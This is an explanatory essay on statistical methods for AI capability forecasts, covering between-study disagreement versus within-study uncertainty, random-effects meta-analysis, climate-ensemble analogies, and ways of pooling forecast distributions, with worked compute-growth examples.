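# Separating disagreement between studies from uncertainty within them in AI capability forecasts

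## Two kinds of spread, and how a compute trend becomes a date

A forecast of AI capability estimates when AI systems will first reach a stated level of performance, or how capable they will be by a given year. Many forecasts extend the past growth of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Published forecasts differ widely. Compute-based models and prediction markets put human-level AI in the 2030s, while the median answer in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and staff checked.

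Most studies also give a range for their own result, so readers face two kinds of spread. Within-study uncertainty is the range a study gives around its central estimate (its single best guess, usually a mean or median), given its own data and assumptions. Between-study dispersion is the spread of central estimates across studies. Suppose six studies, in two groups of three, forecast the year in which an AI system first passes some fixed test. Each entry below gives a median and, in brackets, a range that by the study's estimate has a 90% chance of containing the date.

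| | Study A | Study B | Study C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians agree, intervals wide | 2035 (2027–2043) | 2035 (2027–2043) | 2035 (2027–2043) |
| Medians far apart, intervals narrow | 2029 (2027–2031) | 2035 (2033–2037) | 2041 (2039–2043) |

The outer limits are 2027 to 2043 in both cases, but for very different reasons. When the medians agree, each team is uncertain by about eight years either way. When the medians are far apart, each team claims to know the date to within two years, and the three intervals do not overlap, so at least two must be wrong unless the teams are dating different events.

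The two kinds of spread also call for different responses. When studies have wide intervals around a common median, more data can help if thin data made the intervals wide, but not if the range reflects events still to come. When the intervals are narrow and far apart, it makes more sense to find out why the studies disagree, because more data of the same kind would tighten intervals that are probably too tight already and could leave the gaps open. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* describes how medical statisticians usually handle this common problem. They group studies that resemble each other more closely, or fit a regression of the results on features of the studies. According to the same paper, these methods often fail and leave a substantial spread unexplained.

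### Standard errors and two kinds of interval

A standard deviation measures how widely individual values scatter. A standard error measures how much an estimate, such as a mean, would vary across repeated samples of the same size. With independent observations, the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the data. Collecting more data does not reduce the scatter of the individual values. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* describes confusing the two as one of the most common data-entry mistakes in such reviews.

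A 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. The 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true value if the procedure were repeated many times under ideal conditions. This assumes that the statistical model is right, which matters here because forecasting teams disagree about the model.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a new value, such as the true result of one further study, and it has to allow for differences between studies as well as for error in the average. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, give a clear case from medicine. They combined 16 studies of maternity care in which the same midwife or team looks after a woman throughout. On average this care multiplied the risk of a caesarean by 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 0.99.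 The 95% prediction interval ran from 0.74 to 1.12. So the average effect is fairly well established as a reduction, and yet a comparable new study could have a true effect of zero or a small increase. Their formula shows where the extra width comes from:

$$\hat\mu \pm t\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the estimated average, SE is its standard error, and $t$ is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies. The between-study variance, τ², is the variation in the studies' results that remains after removing the sampling error expected from their own standard errors. Of SE and τ², only SE shrinks towards zero as studies accumulate. Ten studies of training compute could therefore give a precise estimate of the average growth rate and still leave a wide range for what an eleventh would find.

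When forecasters use prediction intervals for AI, as researchers do in medicine, the new study must be "sufficiently similar" to the existing ones, as *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* puts it. An interval for the next study's result also does not necessarily apply to the future event itself. A fitted trend line has both a confidence interval, which reflects uncertainty about the line's position, and a prediction interval for the next AI model, which adds the scatter of individual models around the line.

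### Splitting the total variance

The law of total variance puts the two spreads on one scale. Let Y be the forecast date and imagine drawing it in two stages: pick a study at random, then draw a date from that study's distribution. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid \text{study})]+\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[Y\mid \text{study}])$$

In words, the total variance is the average of the studies' own variances plus the variance of their means. For N equally weighted studies with means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, this becomes

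$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, describes the two terms as measures of uncertainty and disagreement.

If each of the six forecasts in the table is a normal distribution, its 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way. The wide forecasts then have a standard deviation of about 4.9 years (a variance of 23.7), and the narrow ones about 1.2 years (a variance of 1.5). Where the medians agree, the total variance is 23.7 + 0 = 23.7, all of it within the studies. Where the medians are far apart, the average variance within the studies is 1.5 and the spread of the means adds (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24, so the total is 25.5, with 94% of it between the studies. The overall standard deviation is about five years in both cases.

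Forecasts with similar variances can still have different shapes. As Wallis points out, a weighted average of normal distributions need not be normal and can have several peaks. Averaging the scattered forecasts produces three peaks with deep valleys between them, and a probability of about 3.3% for 2031 to 2033, compared with about 13.5% for the forecasts that agree. Whether to use such a mixture as a forecast is disputed. Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, argue for removing the disagreement term when the individual variances are already right on average.

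The law describes a draw from one study picked at random, not the error of the studies' average. If three studies each had an independent error with a standard deviation of five years, their average would have a standard error of 5/√3, or about 2.9 years.

Economists apply the decomposition routinely. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts (2024)* uses it on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, where every respondent assigns probabilities on the same grid and the two parts add up exactly. The decomposition is harder to apply to AI dates because studies often publish only a median and an interval, the distributions tend to have long right tails, and a study that allows some chance of "never" has no finite variance. It is more reliable for growth rates, or for the logarithm of compute, than for calendar years.

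### Three reasons why studies disagree

The 24 in the calculation above could come from independent data, different analyses of the same data, or different definitions of the target, and the calculation doesn't show which.

Independent data produce some disagreement even when the methods are identical, because samples vary by chance. The standard errors indicate how much disagreement to expect. Averaging reduces the error by an amount that depends on what the forecasters share. Wallis models forecasters who each combine a public piece of information with a private one. If each piece has an error variance of 1, a single forecaster who weights the two equally has an error variance of 1/2, and the simple average of three such forecasters has 1/3. Someone who saw all the underlying information would reach 1/4. The simple average never gets below 1/4, however many forecasters are added, because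 they all carry the same public error.

The forecasts in the table that agree look a little suspicious. Three independent estimates, each with a sampling error of five years, would all fall within one year of each other only about one time in a hundred. Medians this close, inside intervals this wide, suggest either that the teams share inputs or that the intervals mostly reflect how unpredictable the future is, which every team judges in the same way.

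Two teams can analyse the same record of training compute differently by fitting different curves, starting in different years or excluding different models. Each set of such choices is a specification. An ordinary standard error is calculated within one specification, so it leaves out the differences between specifications. More papers on the same record would not add independent evidence. Informal judgment varies in a similar way. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. They also cite a 2025 expert survey on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics) by 2040. One quarter of the experts gave this a probability of 81% and another quarter only 30%. This target is about as well defined as any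 in the field, so differing definitions are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

Elsewhere, definitions account for much of the spread. In the 2023 survey, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", which Sarma and colleagues describe as machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. The median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later. The RAND review attributes this gap in one place to the difference in target, since full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, and in another to question wording. Both explanations are plausible. If respondents meant two different events, their answers don't conflict, but if they meant roughly the same event, the answers are unstable.

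The review's clearest example is a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. They may both be right, because they are forecasting different events. Averaging their dates would give the middle of 2037, which is not a forecast of either event. Forecasts have to be about the same event before the disagreement between studies or the uncertainty within them means much.

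### From compute to a date

A forecast based on compute reaches its date in four steps, and uncertainty enters at every one of them.

A compute-based forecast starts with the growth of training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part, while FLOP/s measures a machine's speed. Sarma and colleagues report that training compute for frontier models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies compute by about 1,000 and the higher rate by about 7,800, a difference of almost one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). Their review cites two sources for the range, and readers can't tell from the range alone whether it is one study's interval or the gap between two studies.

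The next step is to account for better algorithms, which reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters do this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. If algorithms now need a third of the operations they needed in the reference year, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶ of effective compute. The growth rates multiply too, so if compute grows fivefold and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Algorithmic gains are hard to project because companies keep some of their techniques unpublished.

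The third step is a fitted link from compute to capability. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or training compute, typically a power law:

$$L = a\,C^{-b}$$

L is the error that training tries to reduce, C is compute, and a and b are constants estimated from past models. Each doubling of C lowers the error by the same fraction, about 3.4% if b is 0.05. Sarma and colleagues note that such laws have held over several orders of magnitude, but that it is unclear how this error relates to general intelligence. A forecaster therefore has to either add a second link, from error to something people care about, or fit capability directly.

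One direct measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in 2025. It measures how long a task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Forecasters often extrapolate the time horizon by calendar date, which combines the effects of compute, algorithms and everything else into a single trend line.

The last step is to set a threshold and find the threshold date, when the projected curve first reaches it. A threshold can be a level of capability, such as a time horizon of one working week, or a level of compute, such as an estimate of what the human brain uses. According to Sarma and colleagues, the brain estimates alone vary by orders of magnitude, depending on what researchers measure and how.

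The forecast date can change substantially even when the measure and threshold stay the same. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster towards the end of that period. According to the review, AI agents would complete week-long subprojects by the late 2020s if the longer trend continued, but the recent pace could bring that forward to late 2026 or early 2027. Both dates come from the same series of measurements, fitted over different years, so the sampling error of either fit alone would not reveal the disagreement.

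## Whether the studies share one true value

Anyone who combines the results of several studies in a meta-analysis has to decide whether the studies share one true value. The common-effect view, which many textbooks call "fixed-effect", is that every study estimates the same number and the results differ only by chance. The random-effects view is that each study has its own true value, and these values vary around an average with variance τ². The two views can lead to very different intervals from the same results.

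### What each view assumes

If $y_i$ is the result of study $i$, the common-effect model is

$$y_i=\mu+\varepsilon_i$$

and the random-effects model is

$$y_i=\mu+u_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(u_i)=\tau^2$$

The term $\varepsilon_i$ is sampling error. In the common-effect model, μ is the one true value. In the random-effects model, μ is the average of the true values, and $u_i$ is the distance of study $i$'s true value from that average. If τ² is zero, the models are the same.

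The common-effect view is most convincing when the studies measure a constant of nature. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter accept it for that case, provided the studies have no flaws. They reject it for most medical and social research, because studies differ in their participants, treatments and outcomes. They make one exception, for a treatment that has no effect, since its true effect would be zero in every study.

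Only some studies of training compute share one true value. The growth in compute of the largest training runs between 2015 and 2025 is a fact about the past, so teams that count the same models over the same years are estimating the same number. But teams that count different models or start in different years are measuring different growth rates, so their estimates could differ and all be right.

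The combined estimate also means something different under each model. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012) point out in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses* that the usual chart looks the same for both, even though one shows the true effect and the other shows the average of a distribution of true effects. That average can hide wide variation between studies. Higgins and colleagues took eight real trials of human albumin, a treatment for critically ill patients, that showed no variation beyond chance. They compared these with 80 invented studies whose results varied widely but were constructed to give exactly the same mean and standard error. A reader who saw only the averages and their confidence intervals could not tell the two sets of studies apart.

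The classical way to give true values a distribution is to treat them as a random sample from an imaginary population of similar values. Higgins and colleagues warn against taking this to mean that the studies themselves are a random sample, because researchers design each new study in the light of earlier ones. They prefer a Bayesian justification called exchangeability, which is a judgement, made before seeing the results, that the true values are probably similar but that there is no reason to expect any particular one to be higher than another. Knowing how the studies differ can undermine that judgement. Someone who thinks growth has sped up would expect a higher rate from a study that starts in 2020 than from one that starts in 2010, and should adjust for the starting year before treating the remaining differences as random.

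### Five growth rates

Suppose five studies estimate that effective compute has grown by 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, each with a standard error of 0.1. The lowest rate means tenfold growth a year and the highest about 63-fold.

A common-effect analysis weights each study by the inverse of its variance, so precise studies count for more:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{s_i^2},\qquad \hat\mu=\frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}$$

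Here $s_i$ is the standard error of study $i$. Every weight is 1/0.1² = 100, so the combined estimate is the plain average, 1.36 (about 23-fold growth a year). Its standard error is 1/√500, or 0.045, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.27 to 1.45. This is hard to reconcile with the individual studies, because the lowest has an interval of about 0.8 to 1.2, the highest has one of about 1.6 to 2.0, and neither overlaps the combined interval.

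Cochran's Q is the usual measure of this kind of conflict:

$$Q=\sum w_i\,(y_i-\hat\mu)^2$$

If $k$ studies differed only by chance, Q would average $k-1$, which is 4 here. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.372, and multiplying by 100 gives a Q of 37.2. Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in six million.

In 1986 DerSimonian and Laird published a simple way to turn the excess into an estimate of τ²:

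$$\hat\tau^2=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i-\sum w_i^2/\sum w_i}\right\}$$

For the five studies, the estimated variance of the true values, τ², is (37.2 − 4)/(500 − 100) = 0.083. When the standard errors are all equal, as they are here, subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the results gives the same answer, 0.093 − 0.1² = 0.083. The standard deviation of the true values, τ, is therefore about 0.29 OOM a year.

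The random-effects analysis then uses weights of $1/(s_i^2+\hat\tau^2)$. The mean is still 1.36, but its standard error is now √(0.093/5), or 0.136. With a multiplier of 2.78, from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval is 0.98 to 1.74. The formula for the prediction interval from the previous section gives 1.36 ± 2.78 × √(0.083 + 0.0186), or about 0.48 to 2.24. This corresponds to growth of between threefold and about 170-fold a year. Higgins and colleagues suggest $k-2$ degrees of freedom as a compromise, since τ² is also an estimate. With three degrees of freedom, the prediction interval would widen to 0.35 to 2.37.

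The limits of this prediction interval also depend on the assumption that the true values are normally distributed, as *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains, and five results are too few to confirm that. Chebyshev's inequality avoids the assumption, but it only guarantees that at least 95% of true values are within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. Even if the estimated mean of 1.36 and standard deviation of 0.29 were exactly right, that range would be 0.07 to 2.65, and Higgins and colleagues call such intervals impractically wide.

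The choice of model matters even more when the studies report different standard errors. Suppose the study that found 1.8 reported a standard error of 0.05, and the others stayed at 0.1. In the common-effect model, its share of the weight would rise from 20% to 50% and pull the average up from 1.36 to about 1.53. In the random-effects model, its share would be about 21% and the average 1.37. When the true values differ by about 0.29, measuring one of them to within 0.05 instead of 0.1 barely changes that study's weight. This is an advantage of the random-effects model for forecasts, because a team can easily get a small standard error by leaving out sources of error.

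### The same estimates with larger standard errors

Now suppose the five central estimates are the same, but each study reports a standard error of 0.3.

| | Standard error 0.1 | Standard error 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Q (4 expected by chance) | 37.2 | 4.1 |
| τ² | 0.083 | 0.003 |
| I² | 89% | 3% |
| Common-effect 95% interval | 1.27–1.45 | 1.10–1.62 |
| Random-effects 95% interval | 0.98–1.74 | 0.98–1.74 |
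| 95% prediction interval (4 df) | 0.48–2.24 | 0.95–1.77 |

The between-study variance, τ², falls almost to zero. Five studies with errors this large would scatter about this much even if they were all measuring the same number, so Q is close to what chance would produce. Whether the same central estimates show real disagreement therefore depends on the size of the reported errors. If the reported errors are too small, the missing error is counted in τ² and looks like disagreement about growth.

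The random-effects confidence interval is the same in both columns because, when the standard errors are equal, it depends only on how widely the results scatter, not on whether sampling error or real differences caused the scatter. The prediction interval does depend on the cause. A new study's true value should be close to the others if the scatter was mostly noise, but it could be far away if the differences were real.

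The cause of the disagreement also affects how seriously to take an outlier. Under the random-effects model, the best estimate of a study's true value is its own result moved towards the average by a fraction $s^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$ of the distance between them. With standard errors of 0.1, the fraction is 11%, so the estimate for the study that reported 1.8 is 1.75. With standard errors of 0.3, the fraction is 97% and the estimate is 1.37. The outlier is good evidence of faster growth in the first case but almost no evidence of it in the second.

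### Why I² does not measure the size of a disagreement

The table includes I², which many meta-analyses report as their main measure of disagreement:

$$I^2=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}\right\}$$

For the original five studies, I² is 33.2/37.2, or 89%. Siemens and colleagues stress that I² is the proportion of observed variance that reflects differences in true effects, and doesn't show how much those effects vary.

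If every distance from the mean and every standard error were a tenth as large, the five studies would report rates between 1.324 and 1.404, each with a standard error of 0.01. I² would still be 89%, but the prediction interval would be 1.27 to 1.45, and for most purposes the studies would agree. More precise measurement also raises I², even when the true values are no further apart. If τ² stays at 0.083, I² should be about 48% when the standard errors are 0.3 and about 99% when they are 0.03.

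A low I² can go with a wide prediction interval. Higgins and colleagues analysed 14 studies that tested how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks. I² was only 22%. The average difference from healthy controls was about 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.53, but the prediction interval was about twice as wide, from −0.01 to 0.74. For forecasts of compute growth, τ is more useful than I² because it is in orders of magnitude a year, so readers can judge whether a value of 0.29 is large.

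### Estimating τ² from a handful of studies

Five studies are too few to estimate τ² precisely. If the true values are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for τ in the original example runs from 0.15 to 0.87, around an estimate of 0.29. With standard errors of 0.3, the estimate is about 0.05 and the interval runs from zero to 0.82. So the near-zero τ² in the right-hand column of the table is weak evidence that the studies agree.

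Estimates of τ are also often exactly zero. Suppose τ is 0.2 and five studies each have a standard error of 0.3. The DerSimonian–Laird estimate would be zero about 40% of the time, and Cochran's test at the usual 5% level would detect the variation only about 16% of the time. More studies improve the estimate, but slowly. In the Bayesian analysis of the 14 task-switching studies, the median for τ² was 0.023, with a 95% interval from 0.000024 to 0.196.

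The older methods ignore this uncertainty. They take the estimate of τ² as exact and multiply the standard error by 1.96. For the five growth rates this gives 1.09 to 1.63, and *Random effects meta-analysis*, a study of how often such intervals contain the true value, cites earlier work in which the conventional method produced falsely high precision. The Hartung–Knapp method corrects the interval in two ways. It calculates the standard error from the observed scatter of the studies around their mean,

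$$\mathrm{SE}_{HK}^2=\frac{\sum w_i^*(y_i-\hat\mu)^2}{(k-1)\sum w_i^*},\qquad w_i^*=\frac{1}{s_i^2+\hat\tau^2}$$

and it replaces 1.96 with a multiplier from a t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. With equal standard errors, this is the interval of 0.98 to 1.74 in the table.

The correction can make the interval too narrow when a few studies happen to agree. Three forecasts that all have a median of 2035, like those in the previous section, have zero observed scatter, so the Hartung–Knapp interval has zero width, however uncertain each team is. Many analysts therefore don't let the interval become narrower than the conventional one. The method also doesn't improve the estimate of τ², which the prediction interval still needs. Even a prediction interval with the right coverage on average needs care, according to *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects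 meta-analysis*. An average of 95% can come from some intervals that contain nearly all the true effects and others that miss a large share of them, and with five studies it is hard to know which kind one has.

Another remedy is to use a Bayesian prior to bring in outside information about τ². This also accounts directly for the uncertainty in τ², but the answer then depends on the prior. For the 14 task-switching studies, Higgins and colleagues obtained a prediction interval of −0.12 to 0.84 with a flat prior on τ, and −0.008 to 0.73 with another common prior also meant to be uninformative. The prior would matter more with five studies. A large collection of earlier meta-analyses is a sensible source for the prior, because it shows how much studies in a field usually differ.

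### An AI trial with borrowed variation

A single study provides no information about τ², so any estimate of it comes entirely from the prior. This applies to METR's randomised trial of developer productivity, published in July 2025. METR timed open-source developers on real tasks from their own projects, and allowed AI tools on some tasks but not on others. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, which surprised them, METR and the experts who had forecast the result. Based on the trial's data alone, a 95% interval for the increase is roughly 2% to 39%.

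A later reanalysis estimated what a comparable new trial might find. It took typical values of τ from 276 meta-analyses of medical trials (about 0.22 on the logarithmic scale of the outcome) and from six meta-analyses in economics (about 0.31). With a medical prior that also used the typical size of average effects, a new trial could find that developers take from half as long to 2.4 times as long with AI tools. The matching economics prior gave a range of 0.42 to 2.8 times as long, and a deliberately vague prior gave roughly one eighth to almost ten times as long. The probability that the tools slow developers down on average was between 66% and 79%, depending on the prior.

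So a result that looks like clear evidence of a slowdown is compatible with large speedups or slowdowns in other settings. But that range comes almost entirely from the borrowed τ, and medicine or economics may not be a good source for it. The analyst suspected that the intervals were still too narrow, since AI tools may speed up some tasks enormously and others hardly at all. The tools also change every few months, so a trial of newer ones would test a different treatment. A prior for compute growth would have a similar problem, because there is no obvious reason forecasts of a technology should differ from each other as much as medical trials do.

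### When only one future exists

In medicine, the between-study variance τ² can reflect real differences in a treatment's effect, since a drug may work better in one hospital's patients than in another's. But effective compute will grow at only one rate over the next five years. If five studies all forecast that rate, any differences between their forecasts beyond sampling error must come from different errors in their methods.

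Higgins and colleagues treat the effect that a study evaluates as the sum of a true effect and a bias, so the between-study variance τ² combines real differences in the true effect with differences in bias. The usual random-effects model cannot separate the two. When studies forecast a single quantity, the true value is the same for all of them, so τ² reflects only differences in bias. The average forecast is then close to the true value only if the biases roughly cancel. Higgins and colleagues repeat an older warning that assuming independent systematic errors with a mean of zero "deserves extreme caution".

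Climate scientists have faced the same question since the early 2000s. Research centres around the world run their climate models on the same scenarios and share the results in an archive. Such a collection of models is called an ensemble. Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2017), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, describe two main ways to interpret an ensemble. The "truth plus error" approach treats each model's output as the true state of the climate plus an error unique to that model, so the truth is at the centre of the ensemble. The "exchangeable" approach treats the Earth as if it were one more model. Other researchers call this a "statistically indistinguishable" ensemble, because nothing sets the truth apart from the models.

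The two interpretations lead to different intervals for the truth, $T$. If $n$ models have mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$\text{truth plus error:}\quad T=\bar x\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\qquad\qquad \text{indistinguishable:}\quad T=\bar x\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n}$$

*Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles* (2010) uses the truth-centred formula, which assumes that the models scatter independently around the truth, and calls this assumption "perhaps somewhat optimistic". If the truth is instead treated as statistically indistinguishable from the models, the interval is wider by a factor of √(n+1), where n is the number of models. Adding models narrows the truth-centred interval towards a point, but the indistinguishable interval never gets much narrower than the spread of the ensemble.

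For the five growth rates, the truth-plus-error interpretation gives a range of 0.98 to 1.74, which is exactly the random-effects confidence interval. The indistinguishable interpretation gives 0.43 to 2.29, slightly wider than the prediction interval because it uses the raw scatter of the results, including sampling error. The choice between a confidence interval and a prediction interval therefore depends on how we assume the future relates to the studies, and it greatly affects forecast dates. If a threshold were six orders of magnitude away and growth stayed constant, it would be reached in about 3.4 to 6.1 years using the confidence interval, or about 2.7 to 12.6 years using the prediction interval.

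A counting argument gives the same contrast without assuming a normal distribution. If each study is independently as likely to be too high as too low, all five will miss on the same side one time in 16, so the range from 1.0 to 1.8 will contain the truth about 94% of the time. If the truth is instead one more draw from the same distribution as the five estimates, it is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so the range will contain it about 67% of the time.

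### What the climate ensembles show

In a 2010 blog post, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble*, the climate researcher James Annan applied this kind of counting to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. From the same set of models, the truth-centred interpretation gave a 90% interval of 2.7 to 3.4 °C and the indistinguishable one gave 2.1 to 4.4 °C. Annan called the narrow range absurd and the wide one "pretty reasonable", although he admitted that this was partly luck, since the most extreme models set its limits. *On the meaning of independence in climate science* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2017) uses normal distributions and gives a truth-centred 95% interval of 3.2 ± 0.3 °C from 19 models. The indistinguishable interpretation would widen that by a factor of √20, to about ±1.3 °C.

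Annan also argues against the truth-centred view without relying on these numbers. Modellers don't know the truth, so they can't build models to scatter evenly around it. And if the view were correct, they could predict the climate almost perfectly by averaging more and more models, without learning anything new about it. An indistinguishable ensemble is easier to explain. Each team makes choices that reflect its honest but uncertain beliefs, and if that uncertainty matches the size of the models' errors, the truth will be a typical member of the group.

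The two views also imply different errors in past data. If the truth is at the centre, the ensemble average's error should shrink towards zero as models are added, and different models' errors should be uncorrelated. If the truth is one more draw, the average's error should never fall much below 71% of a typical model's error, and the errors of any two models should have a correlation of about 0.5. *Understanding the Distribution of Multimodel Ensembles* applies tests of this kind to a later generation of climate models and finds that the second view, the indistinguishable interpretation, fits better except for averages over large regions. That exception may be relevant to AI, because a global growth rate is more like a large-scale average than a detailed map.

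Annan and Hargreaves also found that observations were spread fairly evenly through the ranks of the models, and that the models' range was, if anything, slightly too wide. A reader of the blog post objected that natural variability would keep observations away from the models' average even if the truth-centred view were correct. Annan replied that he and Hargreaves had used long-term averages, in which natural variability is very small compared with the models' errors.

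This is fairly strong evidence for climate models, which researchers can check against observations at thousands of places, but they have much less to check AI forecasts against. Five studies of the growth in effective compute allow one comparison with reality, several years later, and the studies of dates for human-level AI have not yet allowed any. Forecasters who treat the future as one more draw rely mainly on Annan's argument about honest choices, but nobody chose the published AI studies to cover the range of reasonable beliefs.

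### Reality may differ more than the studies do

Sansom and colleagues criticize both interpretations. They call the precision that truth plus error implies "unsupportable", because all climate models share some errors. They also object that the exchangeable approach does not account for the differences between any computer model and the real climate. If every model lacked the same process, the disagreement between them would not reflect that omission.

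A compromise called coexchangeability assumes that the models scatter around a representative model with variance σ², and that reality scatters around the same centre with variance κ²σ², where κ is at least 1. Setting κ to 1 treats reality statistically like another model, while larger values allow for errors that all the models share. *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* (2019) makes a similar assumption, that reality's variance should be at least as large as the models'.

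Sansom and colleagues adopt an earlier suggestion that κ should be 1.2 for surface temperature, and perhaps higher for processes that the models simulate less well. Applied to τ² in the growth-rate example, a κ of 1.2 widens the prediction interval from 0.48–2.24 to 0.33–2.39. A κ of 2 would widen it to −0.28 to 3.00, which includes a decline in effective compute. Analysts have to choose κ in advance because they can't estimate it from observations of the future. Climate scientists can at least compare their models with the past and draw on well-tested physics, but AI forecasters have little basis for judging whether 1.2 or 2 is closer.

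Another option is not to combine the studies. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes combining climate projections as an unresolved problem and recounts a 2021 proposal by Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio. They argue that since nobody can identify a best model, scientists should present the projections of several credible models, and policymakers should choose policies knowing that any one of them may be correct. For the five growth rates, this would mean planning for everything from 1.0 to 1.8 OOM a year without saying which rate is more likely.

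This approach doesn't assume that errors cancel out or that the future resembles a random draw, and it keeps credible extremes from being lost in an average. But planners often need probabilities, for instance to decide how much to spend on preparing for the fastest case. The approach also depends on at least one of the studies being roughly right. If the future is one more draw, there is a one in three chance that growth will fall outside the range of all five studies.

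## Whether disagreement should widen a combined forecast

Planners who want a single probability from several studies have to combine whole distributions, not only central estimates. Statisticians dispute whether the combined distribution should widen when the studies disagree more. Defenders of the mixture, or linear pool, say it should, because any of the studies could be right and their disagreement is real uncertainty. Others favour quantile averaging because they consider the disagreement partly noise in where each study centres its forecast, and they think averaging should remove this noise.

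### One pair of forecasts, two averages

Suppose two studies forecast the date when AI will reach a capability threshold. Both forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 3 years, but one is centred on 2030 and the other on 2040.

A mixture averages the probabilities that the studies give for each date. The first study gives a 50% chance that AI will reach the threshold by 2030 and the second gives about 0.04%, so the mixture gives 25%. Quantile averaging instead averages the dates that the studies give for each probability. The 5th percentiles are about 2025.1 and 2035.1, so the combined 5th percentile is 2030.1, and the medians average to 2035. If $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution of study $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the two methods are

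$$\text{mixture:}\quad F(x)=\sum_i w_iF_i(x)\qquad\qquad\text{quantile averaging:}\quad F^{-1}(p)=\sum_i w_iF_i^{-1}(p)$$

| | Mixture | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2035 | 2035 |
| Standard deviation (years) | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| 90% interval | 2026–2044 | 2030–2040 |
| Chance by 2030 | 25% | 5% |
| Chance of a date within a year of 2035 | 7% | 26% |

By the law of total variance, the mixture's variance is 34, the sum of 9 within the studies and 25 between them. The mixture has peaks at 2030 and 2040, and its density at its mean, 2035, is only half as high as at the peaks. Quantile averaging gives a normal distribution centered on 2035, although that date is in the latest 5% of one study's distribution and the earliest 5% of the other's.

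Weights also work differently in the two methods, as *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates with another pair of normal distributions. Giving one study more weight moves probability between two fixed peaks in a mixture, but in quantile averaging it moves the single peak towards that study. With 70% of the weight on the earlier forecast, the mixture gives a 35% chance by 2030, while the quantile average peaks at 2033 and gives a 16% chance by 2030.

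These differences can change a decision. If preparing for an early date costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth doing whenever the chance of that date is above 20%. With equal weights, a planner who uses the mixture should prepare for 2030, and one who uses quantile averaging should not.

Either method can be more accurate in a single case, depending on when AI reaches the threshold. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far a whole forecast distribution is from the outcome, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single date, it equals the error in years. If AI reaches the threshold in 2030 or 2040, the mixture scores 2.8 and the quantile average 3.4. If AI reaches it in 2035, the mixture scores 1.8 and the quantile average 0.7. The quantile average does better for any date within about 3.7 years of 2035.

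Quantile averaging has a weakness when studies are very far apart. If the second study had centred its forecast on 2080, the combined 90% interval would be 2050 to 2060, a decade that both studies practically rule out. The interval would still be ten years wide, because averaging the quantiles of normal distributions also averages their standard deviations.

Quantile averaging has two further problems when the forecasts are dates. First, if one study gives a 10% chance of "never", it has no 95th percentile, so the quantile average has none either, whatever the other studies forecast. A mixture avoids this problem because it averages the probabilities for each date. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) does this with survival curves, which give the probability that an event has not yet happened. Second, the result of quantile averaging depends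 on whether it averages years or their logarithms. Counted from 2026, the two medians are 4 and 14 years away. Averaging the years gives 9, or a median in 2035, while averaging their logarithms gives about 7.5 years, or a median in 2033. A mixture gives the same probabilities on either scale.

### Rival mechanisms and noisy estimates

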